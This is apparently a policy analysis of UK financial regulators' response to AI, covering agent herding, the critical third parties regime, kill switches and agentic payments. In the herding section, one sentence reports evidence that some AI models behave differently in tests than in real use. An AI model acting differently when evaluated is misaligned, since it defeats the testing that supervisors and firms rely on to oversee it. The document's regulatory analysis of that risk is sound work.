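The surveys are two years apart, which is a long gap when firms' plans for agents cover only the next twelve months. If firms began letting agents trade in early 2027, the next regular survey might not record it until late 2028.

The survey's firm counts also give a small insurer the same weight as a global bank. The two or so firms with broadly autonomous agents could be unimportant to the financial system, or could include a very important one. The FPC also cannot infer from the number of firms using AI whether their models would all sell at once. The share of systems from common suppliers is a clue, but firms may use the same supplier's model for unrelated tasks, and models built separately may still behave alike. The FPC acknowledged in 2025 that the effects of AI inside firms may not show up quickly in the market data it usually watches.

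The survey matters less for the firms that Mills supervises. There are so few of them that her directorate would learn little about any one firm from anonymous, aggregated results, but it can ask each firm directly what it uses AI for.

The Bank has less access to trading firms and hedge funds outside its remit. It holds occasional rounds of meetings with market participants, which it calls market intelligence, partly to hear from such firms. In the 2025 report, the Bank used these meetings to describe high-frequency traders and hedge funds that trade with quantitative models. These firms mostly developed their models in-house, which makes them less likely to herd through a shared supplier. No technique consistently beat the others. Firms that used neural networks generally kept people involved and limited the models with rules. Some firms were experimenting with autonomous trading, but they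 lacked enough good data in many markets, and the models could behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training data.

A survey of regulated firms would probably have missed much of this detail. But the account depends on what firms chose to tell the Bank and describes the market before AI agents became common. The FPC listed regular reporting of AI incidents and more structured market intelligence as possible additions if the risks grew. Incident reports could be especially useful because they would include failures that a firm might not think to mention in a meeting.

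## The dispute over whether existing rules are enough

Mills's remarks on AI attracted very little comment. Coverage of her 2025 speeches dealt mostly with digital assets and gave AI a line or two at most. The most prominent mention seems to have been the opening line of Finadium's piece on her February speech. Nobody disputed her remarks on AI in that coverage, which is unsurprising given how brief they were.

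The Bank as an institution has faced sharper criticism, mainly from MPs, who also criticised the Treasury. Other parts of the Bank are responsible for most of the policies the MPs objected to, so this is not a criticism of Mills.

### The Treasury Committee's charge and the Bank's reply

The House of Commons Treasury Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. In its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed around AI, the FCA to give clearer guidance on accountability, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

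The best argument for acting early is that regulation is slow. Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023, the regulators published its rules in November 2024, and the Treasury made the first designations in July 2026. If new rules for AI took as long, a regulator that waited to start until it saw trading agents cause trouble would finish about three years later. Breeden gave this argument some support in a June 2026 speech, when she said that advances in AI that spring had surprised central banks and that they should prepare for more surprises.

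Breeden rejected the Committee's description in her letter of 1 April 2026. She listed the PRA's model risk principles, the AI Survey, the AI Consortium and the FPC's analysis, and said the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". To show that the PRA's approach worked, she cited the support it had received at the Bank's roundtables with banks and insurers, which she planned to repeat in 2026. That support does not address the Committee's concern about what happens if AI goes wrong, because the firms at the roundtables would not bear all of the harm.

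The Bank was doing a lot, but most of the work Breeden listed was research, discussion and monitoring. Someone could accept that the Bank was doing all of it and still think it was waiting too long.

Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable but did not promise the one the Committee wanted. She instead described scenario analysis, in which the Bank works through a range of plausible outcomes for the economy and markets as AI develops. The Bank would use the results to make its wider stress tests cover those outcomes, and it was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The Committee's stated aim, however, was to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. It is mostly the Bank that learns from scenario analysis, whereas a firm finds out whether it could withstand a shock when it has to run the shock through its own accounts. The operational resilience test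 planned for 2027 will meet part of the request by including threats from frontier AI, but these are cyber threats rather than market shocks.

Breeden did not deal with accountability, because the Committee had addressed that recommendation to the FCA. The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. A month later it reminded firms that use AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This makes clear who is accountable for an agent, but it is less clear how much checking a senior manager must do before trusting one.

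The Committee said it could not see why the Treasury had been so slow on suppliers, and it wanted the FPC to use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury if necessary. Breeden replied that preparations were advancing and that the FPC would keep monitoring them.

### When many firms' agents act alike

The Bank's rules mostly apply to one firm at a time, which may not be enough if many firms' AI agents make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 funds each use an agent that wrongly decides to sell on one trading day in twenty. If the errors are independent, about five funds sell by mistake on a typical day, too few to affect the market much, and twenty or more almost never do. If all the agents run on the same model and make the same errors, all 100 funds sell by mistake together on one day in twenty, and none do on the other days. Each fund's own record is the same in both cases, so a supervisor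 who checked the funds separately, however carefully, could not tell whether they were likely to sell together.

The Bank accepts this, and it has some experience testing collective behaviour. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, financial firms respond to an imagined shock over several rounds, learning what the others have done as they go. Breeden said AI makes this work more important and should change how central banks do it. One reason may be that central banks can put AI agents through a simulated crash many times, which would be hard to do with a bank's traders.

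The Bank is trying this with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. In the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which started in June, agents built on large language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with simpler agents that follow fixed rules, look for what makes their behaviour correlate, and test whether they make market stress worse. The comparison is useful because markets already contain many simple trading programs, and the Bank needs to know whether language models add a new danger.

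The BIS also suggests exploring ways to shape the agents' behaviour. Breeden suggested doing this by building public policy goals into an agent's objective function, the measure it tries to maximise. An agent that maximises only its fund's returns might sell as soon as prices start to fall. If its objective also included a penalty for selling into a falling market, it might keep its holdings. But the fund would then bear losses for the benefit of everyone else, so few funds would choose such an agent unless a rule made their competitors do the same.

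Project Logos does not appear to have published results by early December 2026. Some evidence from the United States is reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who work in the Federal Reserve system, used large language models to repeat classic experiments on herding among investors. In such experiments, participants have some private information about an investment and can also see what the market is doing. The AI agents relied mainly on their private information. Hansen and Lee concluded that the agents made more rational decisions than people, and suggested that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

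This is good evidence against herding in which investors copy the crowd. It is much weaker evidence about the kind in the example of the 100 funds, because agents that run on the same model and read the same news can all decide to sell without copying each other.

Simulations may also mislead. Breeden mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, so an agent that trades steadily in a simulated crash might not do so in a real one. The agents in a central bank's simulation may also differ greatly from those that trading firms build, which would have their own data, instructions and limits. The project could still show which features of an agent make herding more likely, so supervisors would know what to ask firms about.

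### Whether a firm can answer for its AI supplier

A bank that buys an AI model is responsible for the results much as if it had built the model. If a supplier updates a fraud-screening model that several banks use, and the new version starts blocking genuine payments, a well-run bank would notice, switch to a fallback and compensate its customers. It seems fair to hold the bank responsible for all of that. But the bank probably can't find out what went wrong inside the model, and it has no way of knowing that other banks have the same problem.

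Financial firms and AI suppliers have done some work on dividing these responsibilities. In October 2025, a taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together UK authorities and industry, published a "Shared Responsibility Model". Breeden described it as an agreed baseline for managing security risks between AI providers and financial firms. It is a sensible start, but managing security risks does not prevent an AI model from giving bad answers.

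The critical third parties regime deals with the part of the problem that a single bank can't solve. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, after consulting the suppliers themselves, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA. The regulators then oversee them jointly and can gather information, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The rules set outcomes that suppliers must achieve, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026), so they resemble the Bank's other rules.

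The regime covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, not the rest of its business. It also leaves firms' own duties in place. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* lists these as due diligence, risk management and contingency planning.

The Treasury has now designated nine suppliers as critical third parties. The first four designations, covering Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (in each case a UK or European subsidiary), took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury announced five more: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported that the government expects the total to stay small. The regulators are seeking views until 19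 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

The Treasury therefore met the Committee's deadline for the big cloud providers, but only partly for AI. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, none of the nine mainly develops AI models, though Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to such models through their cloud services. The regulators may be able to oversee some of these models if they count the models among the systemic services. The Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as the use of AI expands, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

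Even if the Treasury designated every large AI developer, the regime would not solve the herding problem, because its purpose is to manage the risk that a supplier's services fail or are disrupted. It is meant for events such as an outage on a platform like Aladdin, through which BlackRock has provided investment management technology to other financial institutions for over 20 years. But if a shared AI model worked as its developer intended and led hundreds of clients to make the same trade, nothing would have failed, and the regime apparently would not apply.

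### Rules that assume a responsible person

Breeden gave her speech on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. Her most immediate worry was AI's growing ability to carry out cyber attacks, but her doubts about the rules arose from AI's use in trading and payments. She said the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a "human in the loop", a person who approves or checks an agent's work, for every action. She said more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed".

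Current rules rely on named executives to answer for what happens in their part of a firm, and on staff to notice problems in time to stop them. AI agents mainly threaten the second safeguard, because an agent that places hundreds of orders a minute may do its damage before anyone looks at a screen. A regulator can still punish an executive who let the agent trade without a loss limit. But liability under the Senior Managers Regime depends on whether the executive took reasonable steps. If the agent behaved in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the executive may have a good defence, which would leave no one accountable for the harm.

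In trading, Breeden argued that regulators now had to ask whether each firm uses its models well and "whether the system can also observe and contain" the models' behaviour. One idea she raised for further study was a guardrail similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Popowicz reported that by September Bailey was also calling for an AI kill switch.

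A circuit breaker would be much easier to fit into the existing approach than a kill switch for AI. Exchanges already have circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, whatever the reason. A switch that stopped only AI agents would require a definition of an AI agent and a way of knowing which orders came from one. It would also remove both buyers and sellers, which could make it harder for everyone else to trade. Any halt would be awkward for the clearing houses Mills supervises, since they need current prices to calculate how much margin to collect.

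So far, people have mostly used AI agents for recommendations and then paid for things themselves. Technology companies, payment systems and merchants are working to automate the payment too, so that a customer could ask an agent to "refill my fridge". Breeden thought the biggest issues would be for regulation and industry standards. She asked how customers could give secure consent, especially to a series of payments, who would bear the loss from a mistake or fraud, and how the authorities could prevent a set of closed networks from forming as AI firms and payment systems each develop their own protocols. She did not propose answers, but said the Bank was leading work on the next generation of retail payment infrastructure, which should be able to support payments by agents.

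Suppose an agent meant to refill the fridge spends £400 at a fraudulent online shop. Under UK payment law, liability depends heavily on whether the customer authorised the payment. This customer authorised the agent, but not that shop or that amount. There is a case for making the customer, the bank or the company that built the agent bear the loss, and naming a responsible manager at the bank doesn't settle which of them should. The firms would first have to establish which system started the payment, whom it was acting for and what it was authorised to do, as Business Quarter noted in its report on the FPC's November assessment. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. These restrictions are understandable while liability is unclear, but they could also lead to the closed networks that Breeden wants to avoid.

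### Whether Breeden changed the Bank's position

Seers wrote in a Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, that Breeden's speech had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation after years in which the Bank insisted that existing frameworks were enough.

Breeden's own words were more tentative. She said regulators "must keep asking" whether technology-agnostic frameworks remain sufficient, and in her April letter she had already said the Bank was keeping its approach under review. Mills had also allowed for adapting the rules, and her principle of "same risk, same regulatory outcome" does not require the same rules. If a human trader and an AI agent could do the same damage to a market, the Bank might need different controls on each to get the same result.

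Breeden was mostly applying the test that the Bank had set in 2025, but she seemed to think it more likely that the rules would fail. The Bank's example in 2025 was cloud computing, where the existing rules already made sense and only needed explaining. In June 2026 Breeden questioned an assumption behind the rules, that people can supervise events as they happen. Seers was right to notice the change, but the phrase "bespoke AI regulation" goes further than Breeden did.

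Since then, regulators seem to have clarified existing rules more than they have written new ones. The Bank contributed to the Financial Stability Board's twelve practices for responsible AI adoption, including testing, model governance and incident management.

The FCA went into most detail on agents. On 24 November it published its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA was most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others later as they develop. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*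 that a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider.

This is a significant warning to AI companies, some of which may never have dealt with a financial regulator. But the FCA is applying the existing authorisation requirement to a new kind of product rather than creating a separate regime for agents. The Treasury may go further in payments. According to Breeden's June speech, it planned to consult on how payment services regulation should adapt to payments by AI agents.
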